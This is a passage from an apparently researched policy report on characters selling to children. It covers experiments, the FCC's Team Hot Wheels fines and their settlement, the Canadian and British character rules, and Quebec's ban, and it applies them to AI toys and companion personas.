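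In a later experiment that bears more closely on trust, children aged 8 to 12 watched a sponsored video by an influencer, an online personality whom companies pay to promote products. Children who correctly recalled a notice about the sponsorship were more likely to understand that the video was selling something, and this understanding reduced their desire for the product. The notice also lowered their opinion of the brand, but only if their parasocial relationship with the influencer was weak or moderate. This is roughly what the trust reason predicts, and it suggests that labels may work least well for the children most attached to the seller.

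Some reviewers have doubted that children need special protection. *Children and Advertising* (1999), in a journal on marketing to children, found little evidence that they are especially vulnerable or that advertising directly affects their behaviour. It also dismissed debates about the age at which children understand commercials as fruitless. The results from Ross and colleagues fit part of this argument, because the celebrity influenced sceptical 14-year-olds as well as eight-year-olds. But they also make it hard to argue that endorsements do nothing. If understanding commercials provides little defence, some older people probably need protection too.

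### Characters on packages

Most later experiments on characters and selling have used packaging, which is simpler to alter than a television programme. The Society Pages, a sociology site, describes two. In one, children tasted a cereal that the researchers called either Healthy Bits or Sugar Bits, from a box with or without a cartoon penguin. The children generally preferred Healthy Bits, but they thought Sugar Bits with the penguin tasted as good as Healthy Bits without it. In the other, researchers at the Rudd Center, which studies food policy, found that children preferred graham crackers, gummy snacks and even carrots when the package showed a popular cartoon character.

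The effect can be large. Sesame Workshop, the producer of *Sesame Street*, found that 78% of children chose a chocolate bar over broccoli when neither had a sticker. When the broccoli had a sticker of the puppet Elmo, the share choosing broccoli rose from 22% to 50%. Sesame Workshop did not measure whether the sticker made the broccoli taste better to the children.

Kraak and Story (2015) reviewed 11 experiments on cartoon mascots and media characters, published between 2004 and 2014, with children aged 2 to 11. In the studies that measured recognition, 60% to 90% of the children recognised popular characters. Characters could lead children to eat more fruit and vegetables, but familiar characters had a stronger influence on their choices of sweets and biscuits. A company selling sweets would therefore gain more from using a character than a public health campaign would.

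For very young children, a picture of a familiar character can even outweigh obvious defects. UofL News' *Powerful force* (2014) reports that the psychologists Judith Danovitch and Candice Mills asked four-year-olds to choose between new, good-quality items and ones that were dirty, broken or missing parts. When the damaged item had a familiar character on it, children chose it up to 74% of the time. They seldom chose damaged toys without the picture. The children could see the defects, so not knowing what advertising is for can hardly explain their choice.

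The effect of characters on packages supports the idea that characters influence children apart from any confusion between shows and commercials, since packages don't interrupt programmes as commercials do. It is weaker evidence that children trust the characters, because a child gets no advice from a picture of Elmo and may simply want to own it.

Characters that appear mainly in advertisements seem to be less persuasive. The review *What Is Influencer Marketing and How Does It Target Children?* (2019) distinguishes brand mascots such as Tony the Tiger, which companies create to sell their own products, from characters licensed from films and television. Building affection for a mascot takes a lot of time and money, so companies often license a character that children already love. *Using Animated Spokes-Characters In Advertising To Young Children* (2004) found that earlier research had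 generally failed to show that animated figures in advertisements make children want the product. Interviews with 158 children aged 2 to 5 similarly found that they readily recognised and liked an animated advertising character, but that it had little influence on which product they preferred.

One explanation is that the character needs an earlier relationship with the child, which would fit the FCC's concern about trust. The experiments differ too much in their products and measures to establish this. If it is correct, an AI companion would be more like Elmo than Tony the Tiger, because users normally become attached to the persona through conversations unrelated to a product.

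### Toys that answer back

Toys with built-in chatbots can hold a conversation, unlike the characters in these experiments. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), from an American group that reviews media for families, examined three of these toys: Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. Its researchers talked to them through accounts set to ages between 6 and 13, and concluded that the makers had designed the toys to form emotional bonds. Some toys sold as always-available companions allowed only 30 hours of free use a month, so a child who had grown attached to one could lose the ability to talk to it unless a parent paid.

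These tests show how the toys behave when adults talk to them, but not how attached children become or whether an attached child would want whatever the toy recommended. Common Sense Media also polled parents and found that 22% wanted AI toys to serve as companions, while 56% explicitly did not. Parents' wishes are a reason to regulate the toys, but not evidence of how much a toy can persuade a child.

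Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), an advisory from a group that campaigns against marketing to children, reports that 75% of children aged 3 to 10 believed Amazon's voice assistant Alexa always tells the truth. The figure comes from 2017 work by Druga and colleagues, which predates the current chatbots and has "initial explorations" in its title. It may not apply to other devices, and believing Alexa about the weather is different from buying what it recommends. Still, a child who thinks a speaker never lies has little reason to doubt its sales pitch.

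Fairplay also reports that Gabbo, a toy made by Curio, introduces itself to children as their "friendly, trustworthy buddy". Curio plans a subscription that would unlock more features. Fairplay warns that the company could use what it knows about a child to have the toy ask for an upgrade, but does not say that Curio has done this.

Kunkel's results suggest that a child would find such a pitch hard to notice. Television commercials usually have louder sound, faster cuts and stranger voices than the programmes around them, and he thought these differences might help young children recognise a commercial even when it featured the same character as the programme. Host selling still confused many of them. A talking toy recommends a product in the same voice and at the same pace as it says everything else, so those differences would be missing unless the company added them.

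Researchers could adapt Kunkel's design to find out. Children would spend several weeks with a talking toy, then hear either that toy or an unfamiliar one recommend a snack, with or without a spoken warning that it was an advertisement. If the warning worked equally well with both toys, a labelling rule would probably be enough. If children recognised the advertisement but still wanted the snack more when their own toy recommended it, that would support a ban on selling through such toys.

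## The Hot Wheels cases, 1969 to 2025

In September 1969 the ABC network began showing *Hot Wheels*, a Saturday-morning cartoon about a club of teenage racing drivers that shared its name with the model cars Mattel had launched the year before. Topper, a rival toy maker, complained to the FCC that the cartoon was really a half-hour advertisement for Mattel's cars. The FCC largely agreed. It let ABC keep the show but told stations to log more of it as advertising time, because it seemed designed more to sell cars than to serve its audience. ABC dropped the cartoon in 1971.

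Topper objected to the Hot Wheels programme itself, regardless of the commercials shown during it, and not to host selling. The FCC accepted that a programme's purpose could make it advertising. Half a century later, when a programme's purpose no longer counted, the FCC fined more than 100 stations over another Hot Wheels cartoon only because they had run a commercial for a toy garage during it.

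### Deregulation and the toy shows

According to *Return to Hot Wheels* (Rostron, 1996), a law review article, the FCC closely monitored the commercial content of children's television during the 1970s, but in the 1980s it declined to replace the industry code that the NAB had abandoned. In June 1984, six months after dropping its proposed quotas for children's programmes, it also abolished its guidelines on how much advertising any television station could carry. It reasoned that competition would limit commercials because viewers would turn away from stations that ran too many, but it did not explain why young children would do so.

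Toy companies took advantage of the change. Mattel's *He-Man and the Masters of the Universe* reached television in September 1983, and Hasbro's *Transformers* followed a year later. Companies had sold merchandise based on children's shows for decades, but they had usually made the toys after a show became popular. Now they made the toys first or planned the toys and the show together. Action for Children's Television, the group behind the 1970 petition, asked the FCC to treat such shows as commercials, but the FCC refused in 1985.

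The group did better in court. In 1987 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the FCC had not justified dropping its advertising limits for children's programmes. The FCC had maintained for years that the market would not give children the protection they needed, and the judges thought it could not abandon that view without a proper explanation. They sent the question back to the FCC but did not order it to restore any limit.

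Congress acted before the FCC had produced a new rule. President Reagan blocked a first bill in 1988 by leaving it unsigned, and the Children's Television Act became law in 1990 without President Bush's signature. The Act limited advertising to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, and these limits still apply. It also required the FCC to consider how well a station had kept to the limits whenever the station applied to renew its licence.

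### Why a show built to sell a toy stayed lawful

The Act limited advertising minutes but left the FCC to decide what counted as advertising. If a whole toy-based show counted, no station could broadcast it without breaking the limits. According to Rostron, Congress worried that children's programmes had turned into a "video equivalent of a Toys-R-Us catalog", and the FCC did not deal with the problem.

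In 1991 the FCC defined a program-length commercial as a program "associated with a product, in which commercials for ...". Under this definition, a toy company could invent a bear, pay for a cartoon about him and build each episode around an accessory it will sell in the shops that month. A station could show the cartoon every Saturday without counting any of it as advertising, as long as it didn't air a commercial for the toy bear during an episode.

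According to Rostron, the FCC defined the term so narrowly because it thought broader proposals raised First Amendment problems and threatened excellent programmes such as *Sesame Street*. The second reason is stronger than it may look, because *Sesame Street* has sold a great many toys, and a child watching Elmo cannot tell whether the programme or the doll came first. To separate *Sesame Street* from *He-Man*, a regulator would have to investigate why each was made and who profited from the toys, then judge whether the story was good enough to excuse the merchandise. Courts are wary of letting a government agency make that kind of judgement about television.

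This explanation does not account for every proposal the FCC rejected. The FCC also turned down limited rules proposed by the Children's Television Workshop, which made *Sesame Street*, and the Donald McGannon Communication Research Center. Those rules would have governed only where commercials could appear, not the programmes themselves. Toy makers and broadcasters were pleased with the outcome.

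Rostron preferred to let stations broadcast what they liked and have the FCC review the results at licence renewal. With help from experts on children and television, the FCC would weigh the producer's intent, the number and placement of commercials, and any profit-sharing deal between advertisers and producers. This approach would have covered the toy shows, but a station would have learned whether its programmes were acceptable only at renewal, possibly years later. Under the 1991 definition, a station employee can check a programme in a minute, because they only have to see whether the product in the commercial is associated with the show.

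The definition fits the FCC's concern with confusion. In 1991 the FCC wrote that children already struggled to distinguish programmes from unrelated commercials, and that a show mixing the two would confuse them further. The definition does much less to limit a character's power to sell. A few children in Kunkel's experiment chose the Smurf cereal after a Smurf cartoon. If they are any guide, a toy-based show can sell toys with no commercial in it.

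The FCC enforced the policy very strictly within its narrow scope. In 2008 it found that a station had broadcast a program-length commercial because a Nintendo advertisement during *Pokémon* showed half of the letter M and the letters "ON" from the *Pokémon* name for slightly more than one second. A station in Spokane got into similar trouble over a brief reference to *Yu-Gi-Oh!* trading cards during *Yu-Gi-Oh!*. The Nevada Broadcasters Association's *A Closer Look at Multi-Million Dollar Proposed Fines for Program-Length Commercials* explains that stations could easily make this mistake because a cartoon character might turn up unexpectedly in an advertisement for a video game. On a single day in 2010 the FCC proposed seven fines for such violations, some as high as $70,000.

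### Team Hot Wheels

Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of American television stations, used to distribute a block of children's programmes called KidsClick. It supplied the block to its own stations and to those of other companies, including its competitor Nexstar. One of the programmes was *Team Hot Wheels*, a cartoon based on Mattel's cars. Between 10 November and 16 December 2018, a commercial for the Hot Wheels Super Ultimate Garage playset ran 11 times during eight half-hour episodes.

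Someone at Sinclair had noted that the commercial should not run during Hot Wheels programmes. But Sinclair had recently changed how it passed on such restrictions, and the note never reached the traffic department, which schedules commercials, according to Communications Daily's *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024). When Sinclair discovered the mistake, it pulled the commercial from the show.

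The violation became public almost immediately, but the FCC did not act for well over a year. At the time, stations had to put a report on their children's advertising in an online public file every three months. One report, filed on 28 January 2019, listed the commercial, the show, the dates and the number of airings. In June 2020 stations began applying to renew their licences, and had to state on the application form whether they had complied with the limits on children's advertising and the policies on host selling and program-length commercials. Several said they had not and explained why. That November Sinclair told the FCC's staff that 85 of its stations had shown the commercial.

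The FCC first proposed a $20,000 fine for a single station in Baltimore, which belonged to another company and had carried the same broadcasts. The owner paid. In September 2022, the FCC dealt with most of the other stations in a single notice of apparent liability (a proposed fine that the company can contest), *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation*. All four commissioners then in office voted for it.

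Some of the stations that Sinclair did not own argued that they were less to blame because the commercial had arrived embedded in the programme. One Nexstar station said it had no means of inserting commercials into the network's programmes. The FCC replied that a station cannot delegate responsibility for what it broadcasts, whatever its contract with a supplier says. It fined neither Mattel, which stood to sell the garages, nor any advertising agency, because its rule binds the broadcaster.

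### How the FCC calculated the fines

The base fine for breaking the limits on children's advertising is $8,000. The FCC raises or lowers it based on the number and length of the violations, the period they cover, whether the station had an effective system for preventing them, and the station's explanation. It can also consider earlier offences and ability to pay. It found reasons to raise every station's fine and no reason to lower any.

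Each episode counted as one violation, even if the commercial ran twice during it, so most stations had eight. Two stations showed the episodes on two channels and had 16 each. One Sinclair station in Birmingham, Alabama, showed only seven episodes.

| Owner | Stations and fine for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sinclair | 82 at $32,000 and 1 at $28,000 | $2,652,000 |
| Nexstar | 7 at $26,000 | $182,000 |
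| 17 other groups | 21 at $20,000 and 2 at $40,000 | $500,000 |
| All 19 groups | 113 stations | $3,334,000 |

Nexstar's stations paid more than those of the smaller groups because Nexstar is a large company, and the FCC did not want its fines to become an affordable cost of doing business. Sinclair was larger still, and in the previous 17 years the FCC had fined its stations five times and admonished them six times for program-length commercials. All 11 decisions dated from 2006 to 2010, so Sinclair had a fair argument that they were old, but they made it hard for the company to claim it didn't know the policy. The FCC called the 2018 broadcasts a "textbook violation" and remarked that no employee had noticed in more than a month.

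Sinclair reported revenue of $6.13 billion for 2021, so the total fine equaled less than four hours of that revenue. It averaged about $4,000 for each episode on each station.

### Carr's dissent and the majority's answer

Two years later the FCC made the fines final without reducing them. It adopted the order in August 2024 by three votes to two and released it in September. *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation, et al* found that all 19 groups had broken the limits "willfully and repeatedly". In communications law, "willfully" means only that the station meant to do the act, so a station that deliberately broadcasts a commercial can break the rule willfully without knowing it applied.

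Commissioner Brendan Carr dissented, though he agreed that Sinclair had broken the rule. TV Technology's *FCC Orders $3.3M in Fines Against 113 TV Stations for 'Kid Vid' Violations* quotes him at length. He noted that stations may broadcast *Team Hot Wheels* and may broadcast commercials for Hot Wheels toys, and said the violation arose "because Sinclair combined the two". In his view, a technical error at one facility had caused the problem, Sinclair had fixed and reported it, and the FCC would ordinarily have negotiated a settlement but had instead decided to "throw the book" at the company. He predicted an end to FCC penalties based on "stacked penalties, creative math, surprise standards, and extraneous behavioral conditions".

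Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, replied that the order was "virtually identical" to the 2022 notice, which Carr had voted for without comment. That is a good answer to the charge that the order came as a surprise, but it does not show that the calculation was right.

Carr's complaint about stacked penalties is partly mistaken. The FCC set a single base fine for each station and raised it because of the number of episodes, as it had in earlier cases. If it had charged $8,000 for every episode, Sinclair would have owed $5,304,000, twice the actual fine. The FCC did warn broadcasters that it might multiply the base fine by the number of episodes in future.

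His argument was stronger if he meant that the FCC had multiplied one mistake by 83 stations. A separate penalty makes sense for a station with a different owner, which had its own duty to check what Sinclair sent. For stations with the same parent company, the number of stations reflects how many children might have seen the commercial, but it is a poor measure of how careless the company was. The potential audience may still be a sensible basis for a fine, but the FCC also cited Sinclair's national reach as a reason to raise the amount for each station, so it seems to have counted the audience twice.

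Sinclair also asked for credit because it had reported itself and had a detailed system for preventing such errors. The majority answered that the system was "far from effective" because it had "failed eight separate times within a period of several weeks". Carr called this circular, since a company needs credit for its internal controls only when they have failed. He had a point, because all eight failures came from one lost message. The refusal to reward self-reporting is more worrying for anyone designing a similar rule, because a company that expects the full penalty after reporting itself has less reason to do so, unless it thinks the regulator will find out anyway or impose a larger penalty for concealment.

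### The settlement

Sinclair and the other broadcasters asked the FCC to reconsider. By the time it responded, Carr was its chairman. On 27 June 2025, two FCC bureaus settled with Sinclair for $500,000, less than a fifth of the original fine (FCC, *Sinclair Broadcast Group, LLC, Applications for Renewal of License and Pending Matters*, 2025). Sinclair probably paid less than that for the Hot Wheels violations alone, because the settlement also covered unrelated matters, including 63 days on which a station in Rochester, New York, had broadcast programmes without their closed captions.

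Sinclair admitted the facts but did not admit breaking the law. It also agreed to a two-year compliance plan (The Desk, 2025). In return, the bureaus promised not to use the facts of the case when setting the size of any future penalty, unless new evidence emerged. The far more extensive Hot Wheels violations should therefore not raise Sinclair's next fine, as its 11 earlier violations had helped to do in 2022.

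Sinclair also got its licences renewed. The dispute had helped delay renewals for nearly all its stations by several years, and under the agreement it had to pay only if the FCC granted them first. Communications Daily's *FCC Settles $2.6 Million Forfeiture Against Sinclair for $500,000* quotes lawyers who said that broadcasters often settle such matters when they are preparing to buy or sell stations. Clean licences may well be worth more than $2 million to a company in that position.

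Christopher Terry, a media law professor at the University of Minnesota, told the same publication that it looked like "a sweetheart deal" for a broadcaster friendly to President Trump. The terms are generous to a repeat offender, but they are also roughly what Carr, then in the minority, said in 2024 should have happened from the start, so favouritism is not the only explanation. Other groups settled too. Cunningham Broadcasting, which has close business ties to Sinclair, later reached an agreement that renewed six licences, according to TV Technology's *FCC Settles Longstanding Investigation of Cunningham Broadcasting; Renews Six Station Licenses*.

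A child who saw the commercial at age six in 2018 was 12 or 13 when Sinclair settled, at or just past the rule's age limit.

### The FCC's power to fine after Jarkesy

Carr and his fellow dissenter, Nathan Simington, also doubted whether the FCC could still impose fines. In June 2024, the Supreme Court had held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment entitles the accused to a jury. Simington vowed to vote against every fine until the FCC had determined the limits of its authority.

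The majority answered in a footnote that the FCC's fines work differently. A company that refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department sues it in federal court, where the company can have a jury. Industry lawyers expected judges to reject this argument because the Justice Department does not pursue most unpaid fines, so the trial might never take place.

The question reached the Supreme Court in cases involving two telephone companies. The FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine, and another upheld Verizon's. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the FCC, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains.

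The FCC won because the Court held that its fines are not binding. The FCC cannot seize a company's money, an unpaid fine accrues no interest, and the FCC may not use the fine against the company in other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment. The Justice Department has five years to sue, and if it does, it must prove the case from the beginning to a jury that gives no weight to the FCC's findings. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the only legal effect of the FCC's order is to allow that lawsuit. Since the order takes nothing from the company, the FCC can issue it without a jury.

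So the 2024 majority was right about the Constitution, but the decision makes FCC fines easier to ignore. Law360 (2026) concluded that companies now have less incentive to pay voluntarily and that the Justice Department will have to bring costly collection suits. The law firm Lerman Senter's *Supreme Court Upholds Federal Communications Commission's Enforcement Authority* tells clients that not paying "may still be an option", but warns that fighting a case costs money and can damage a company's reputation. Three weeks after the ruling, lawyers were unsure how the FCC would respond, and Broadband Breakfast's *Impact of Supreme Court's FCC Fine Ruling Still Unclear* (2026) reported that small fines might become less common.

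Fines for advertising to children are mostly small. The Justice Department seems unlikely to go to a jury trial to collect $20,000 from a Tennessee station over an ad for a toy garage. Sinclair's $2.65 million fine might have justified a trial, but the jury would have heard that a message was lost and that the company reported the violation itself.

The FCC still controls licences. It is not allowed to use an unpaid fine against a station at renewal, but it can probably consider the conduct behind the fine, because the Children's Television Act requires it to consider how well the station kept to the advertising limits. The Sinclair case suggests that a delayed renewal is the stronger threat. It is also easier to abuse, since an agency can delay a renewal for years without proving anything to a jury. Carr has cited the delay in Sinclair's renewals as a precedent for his own actions against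 CBS and other networks, which shows how easily a tool for enforcing those limits can be used in other disputes.

Congress could give another agency a power to fine modelled on the FCC's, and after the 2026 ruling such a law should survive a Seventh Amendment challenge. But an AI company has no broadcast licence to renew, so if it ignored a fine for letting a persona sell, enforcement would depend on whether the government was willing to sue.

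### How violations come to light

In the *Team Hot Wheels* case, the FCC acted only after more than 100 stations had told it that they broadcast the commercial. The FCC described no viewer complaints or monitoring by its own staff in its account of the case.

The stations did so partly because they were likely to be caught if they lied. A television commercial airs at a scheduled time to everyone watching, and anyone can record it. Stations also keep logs of what they broadcast. Once Sinclair knew that the commercial had been in its feed, it could work out which stations had shown it, in which episodes and how often. Other companies had carried the same feed and were filing their own reports, which could have exposed a Sinclair station that kept quiet.

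At licence renewal, each station then had to state whether it had kept to the limits. Some certified that they had, even though they had already described the violation in their public files. The FCC could see the contradiction by comparing the two documents, and said it would take up the false certifications separately. Without the public file entries, a false answer at renewal would have been much harder to spot.

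The system still depends on people filling in forms. Three Sinclair stations admitted putting reports in their public files late, and the FCC found that at least 21 of the reports were more than a year overdue. Since 2020, the FCC has required reports on children's advertising annually instead of quarterly. A persona's sales pitch in a private conversation has no public schedule, so a rule for companions would depend even more on what the company chose to record and report.

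This reliance on self-reporting also makes it difficult to say how often broadcasters have broken the rules. There seems to be no published count of host-selling violations since 1974. The partial figures, such as Sinclair's 11 earlier penalties and the seven notices on one day in 2010, cover only program-length commercials that the FCC learned about and chose to pursue. A total would depend heavily on the counting method. By the FCC's method, the 113 stations broadcast 919 program-length commercials in the autumn of 2018, all because one message did not reach the traffic department.

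## Character rules in Canada and Britain

The FCC's policy restricts advertising by a cartoon bear only around the bear's own show. In Canada, the bear cannot sell cereal to children at any hour. In Britain, whether the bear can sell to children depends on the product, the time of day and possibly whether the bear is a cartoon or a puppet. Quebec bans almost all advertising to children under 13, whether or not a character appears in it.

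### Canada's rule follows the character

Clause 7 of Ad Standards' *The Broadcast Code for Advertising to Children* forbids advertisers to use a character, puppet or real person that children know well or see in children's programmes to endorse a product. The rule applies whichever show the character comes from. The code covers commercials shown in or next to programmes for children under 12, and commercials aimed at children during other programmes.

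A famous character may appear in a commercial but must not handle, eat or mention the product. Ad Standards, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, gives examples in *The Children's Broadcast Advertising Clearance Guide* (2025). An advertiser may open with a clip from a superhero film and then show a child playing with a toy, but the superhero must not say "Awesome" about it. Pointing at a product's logo also counts as handling the product.

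The FCC's second reason, children's trust, would support a rule close to this one. Ad Standards says the clause is meant to prevent well-known characters from unduly influencing children to buy, and its explanation does not mention confusion.

The exemption for mascots fits that aim less well. An advertiser may use a character it created to sell the products the character was designed for, so Tony the Tiger can sell his cereal. This has some support, since characters made for advertising seem to persuade children less. But the exemption also covers the company's other products and other advertisers who license the character, which protects the company's investment but doesn't benefit children.

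The exemption also leaves the status of toy-based shows unclear. Ad Standards lists Transformers and My Little Pony as characters from children's programmes. Both are also Hasbro toy brands, so under the code's wording they could equally count as characters an advertiser created to sell its toys.

This clause would do little to restrict an AI company. The ban applies to characters that children in general know, and a persona like Mia may be known to only one user. If the ban did apply to her, the exemption would still let her sell her own maker's subscription, and also the sleep app if the app's maker had licensed her.

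Canada is more lenient than the United States about when commercials for a character's products can air. Guidelines published with the code ask broadcasters to avoid showing them during or next to the character's own programme, but only "to the best of their ability", and Ad Standards accepts that this will sometimes happen. A commercial for a Hot Wheels garage during a Hot Wheels cartoon would therefore be poor practice in Canada, but it would not breach the clause as long as no character from the cartoon endorsed the toy.

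Most enforcement happens before broadcast. A nine-member committee, with representatives of the public, the industry and the broadcasting regulator (the CRTC), must approve each finished commercial unless it will run in only one local market. Approval lasts a year. Broadcasters have agreed to follow the code as a condition of their licences. If a commercial breaks the code, the station must stop showing it, but the code itself sets no fines.

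Published complaints are rare, probably because of this screening. The one decision in Ad Standards' *Broadcast Code For Advertising to Children Complaint Case Summaries* (2014) concerns repetition, not characters. A complainant in Ontario reported that two half-hour children's programmes had each shown more than one commercial for the same product. The broadcaster said these were scheduling errors and took steps to prevent more. Ad Standards upheld the complaints but named nobody because the problem had been corrected. By contrast, the FCC originally fined Sinclair millions of dollars for a scheduling error.

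Advance approval works for a 30-second commercial that never changes. Mia generates her recommendation while the user waits, so no committee could review it first. A regulator could at most examine the company's instructions to her and test her with sample conversations.

### Britain's four scheduling rules

British broadcasters must follow the UK Code of Broadcast Advertising (the BCAP Code), which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces. ASA's *Scheduling* has four rules on characters and presenters from children's programmes, which in Britain means programmes made for under-16s.

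The rule on advertising breaks is the closest to the American one. A station must not show a commercial featuring the star of a children's programme in the breaks during or next to that programme. Its stated purpose is to keep programmes and advertisements distinct for children and to minimise confusion. The rule is stricter than the FCC's policy in one way, because it applies even if the star appears in the commercial without selling anything. Characters specially created for advertisements are exempt.

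The 9pm rule bars anyone who appears regularly in a children's programme on any British channel from presenting or endorsing products of special interest to children before 9pm, including during other programmes and on other channels. The rule does not exempt mascots, but it does not cover a mascot with no programme of its own. Nor does it cover products for adults, so a puppet from a children's show could advertise car insurance at noon if the advertisement aired away from the puppet's own programme.

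The 9pm rule mentions puppets but not cartoons, and the rule on breaks includes cartoon characters only "for the purposes of this rule". A literal reading would therefore bar a puppet bear from selling toys at noon but allow a cartoon bear to do so, except in breaks around its own show. This distinction has no obvious purpose, and the code requires advertisers to respect its spirit as well as its letter.

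The other two rules require a two-hour gap before and after a children's programme. One covers advertisements for merchandise based on the programme, and the other covers advertisements in which performers appear in extracts from it. If the bear's show runs from 8:00 to 8:30, a station cannot advertise the toy bear between 6:00 and 10:30. The ASA can widen the gap or forbid the advertisement for as long as the series is running. An American station only has to put some unrelated programme material between the show and the advertisement.

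Clearcast, which checks British television commercials before broadcast, helps stations apply the rule on breaks. According to its *NOG 32. Scheduling*, Clearcast asks advertising agencies to name every artist in a commercial. It then attaches a standard code, listed as "AA" in its *Timing Restrictions*, to tell stations to keep the commercial away from children's programmes featuring any of those artists. A standard code is tidier than the note that went missing at Sinclair, but it still has to reach the person who schedules the commercials.

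The ASA can order a broadcaster to withdraw, change or suspend an advertisement. According to the ASA's *BCAP Code*, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can respond to serious or repeated breaches by fining a broadcaster or by shortening, suspending or revoking its licence. Britain and Canada both leave day-to-day regulation to an industry body, as the FCC did with the NAB in the 1970s. The British and Canadian systems depend less on goodwill than the American one did, because a broadcaster cannot opt out of the code and keep its licence in good standing.

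### Mascots and sweet food

Britain also bans licensed characters and celebrities popular with children from television commercials that promote food high in fat, salt or sugar and directly target children of primary-school age or younger. The ASA defines licensed characters as borrowed characters with no historical association with the product. The ban depends on the commercial's content, so it applies at any hour and next to any programme.

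Advertisers may still use their own "equity brand characters", which they created and which have no identity outside the brand. An advertiser could not use Elmo in such a commercial for a chocolate cereal, but Kellogg's could use Coco the Monkey, the mascot of Coco Pops. This exemption is narrower than Canada's, because advertisers may use the mascot only for the products it was designed to sell.

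The rule has mattered less since 5 January 2026, when a ban took effect on British television advertisements for identifiable "less healthy" food between 5:30am and 9pm, with or without a character. The ban exempts smaller companies and advertisements that promote a brand without depicting a specific less healthy product.

The ASA ruled twice on a complaint about a Kellogg's television commercial that used Coco to advertise Coco Pops Granola, which was not itself high in fat, salt or sugar. In August 2018 it found that the commercial had broken the rule keeping advertisements for foods high in any of these away from programmes for under-16s. Kellogg's asked for an independent review, which the European Audiovisual Observatory describes as relatively uncommon because the applicant must show a "substantial flaw" in the ruling.

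RPC's *Coco's revenge* reports that the ASA then reversed its decision and did not uphold the complaint. The dispute was about whether the branding promoted the sugary cereal as well as the granola. Clearcast had approved the commercial because the granola was prominent enough for parents and children to tell the two apart. The case shows that an advertiser's own mascot can draw a complaint by reminding viewers of another product, though it did not test the rules on programme characters.

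The ASA went further in a 2026 ruling on a paid Instagram advertisement for M&M's, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Less healthy, more scrutiny* (2026). The advertisement showed two cartoon M&M's characters and no realistic food. The ASA decided that the oval yellow character depicted Peanut M&M's, because only that variety is oval and its packets are mainly yellow. It accepted the round green character because several varieties are round. The test was whether consumers could reasonably identify the product from the character, whatever the company intended. By that standard, an AI companion's persona would be an extreme case, since a persona such as Mia is both the mascot and the product.

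### Direct appeals and loyalty

Both countries also restrict what any speaker in a commercial may say. Canadian advertisers must not directly urge children to buy something or ask their parents for it. Ad Standards would reject "Ask your mommy for this doll" but accept "This doll can be found at the toy store". A child who wants the doll will probably ask for it either way, so this rule does little to limit the influence of a character the child already loves.

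The British code similarly prohibits direct appeals to children to buy a product or to persuade someone else to buy it for them. The ASA notes that this rule reflects a practice banned by the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The prohibition is therefore also part of general consumer law, which applies to businesses whether or not they use television.

British rules also forbid advertisements from suggesting that children are disloyal or have let someone down if they do not use a product or service. In food commercials, the ASA also forbids selling to children through emotions such as pity, fear or loyalty. These rules are more relevant than those against host selling to retention appeals, which could easily make a child feel that leaving the service means letting someone down. The BCAP Code covers only broadcast advertising, but a law on companions could borrow the idea.

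Britain also has a rule specifically against exploiting young people's trust. It began as a proposal in the code's section on children. According to ASA records, the drafters moved it to the section on harm and offence during the consultation and extended it to everyone under 18. Of all these rules, it most directly turns the FCC's concern about trust into a general prohibition.

### Quebec and the Irwin Toy ruling

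Since 1980, Quebec's Consumer Protection Act has banned commercial advertising directed at children under 13. To decide whether an advertisement is directed at them, a court considers the product, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where the advertisement appears. Regulations exempt some advertising in children's magazines, in shop windows, on packages and for children's shows. This exempt advertising generally still cannot use characters known to children to promote products, but it can use characters that appear only in advertising.

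Irwin Toy asked a Quebec court in 1980 to declare the ban invalid, and lost. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms came into force after the trial, so on appeal the company also argued that the ban violated its freedom of expression. According to OJEN's *Landmark Case*, a summary for schools, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that the ban infringed that freedom but upheld it because the Charter allows reasonable limits on rights if the government can justify them.

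The 1989 vote was three to two. Much of the evidence that persuaded the majority was American, including what the FTC staff's final report of 1981 had accepted about children under six, even though that report recommended abandoning the proposed US ban. From this evidence the majority concluded that television advertising directed at young children is "per se manipulative". Quebec partly avoided the FTC's difficulty with mixed audiences by considering the advertisement itself as well as who was likely to be watching.

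The evidence on older children was less clear. The studies Quebec submitted put the age at which children can assess advertising as well as adults anywhere between seven and adolescence. The majority held that a legislature protecting a vulnerable group may draw a line within a disputed range if it has a reasonable basis. They recognised that milder measures were available but found evidence that Quebec needed a ban to achieve its aim. They also noted that companies could still advertise toys to parents.

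Justice McIntyre, joined by Justice Beetz, dissented. He thought Quebec had not shown that advertising harmed children. He wrote that children could not always distinguish fact from fiction in advertisements, but that "many adults have the same problem". He also thought that a total ban below an arbitrary age made no attempt at proportionality.

The majority's case is strong for children under six. For those aged 7 to 12 it depends more on deference to the legislature, though Ward and his colleagues' interviews with 11- and 12-year-olds give Quebec's age limit some support. McIntyre made his remark about adults to argue against protecting children, but it could also support protecting some adults. A legislature that wanted to extend *Irwin Toy* to adults would need different evidence, because the majority relied on children's inability to assess persuasion. Most adults who use companions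 can assess it, but their attachment might make them vulnerable.

### What the ban did to purchases

Researchers have used Quebec's two languages to estimate the effect of the ban. English-speaking families there watch more television from Ontario and the United States, which the ban does not cover. In a study published in 1990, the marketing researcher Marvin Goldberg compared English-speaking and French-speaking children in Montreal. The English speakers saw more American commercial television, recognised more toys and had more children's cereals at home. In both language groups, children who watched more of that television had more of the cereals, so cultural differences are less likely to be the whole explanation. But families that allow more commercial television may also be more willing to buy sugary cereal.

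The economists Kathy Baylis and Tirtha Dhar used household spending surveys from 1984 to 1992 to compare fast-food purchases by French-speaking households with those by English-speaking ones, which the ban was less likely to affect. They estimated that the ban had reduced fast-food consumption by US$88 million a year. A press release, the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study*, describes this as a 13% fall in spending. More exactly, the ban seems to have made households less likely to buy fast food in a given week, with little effect on how much they spent when they did.

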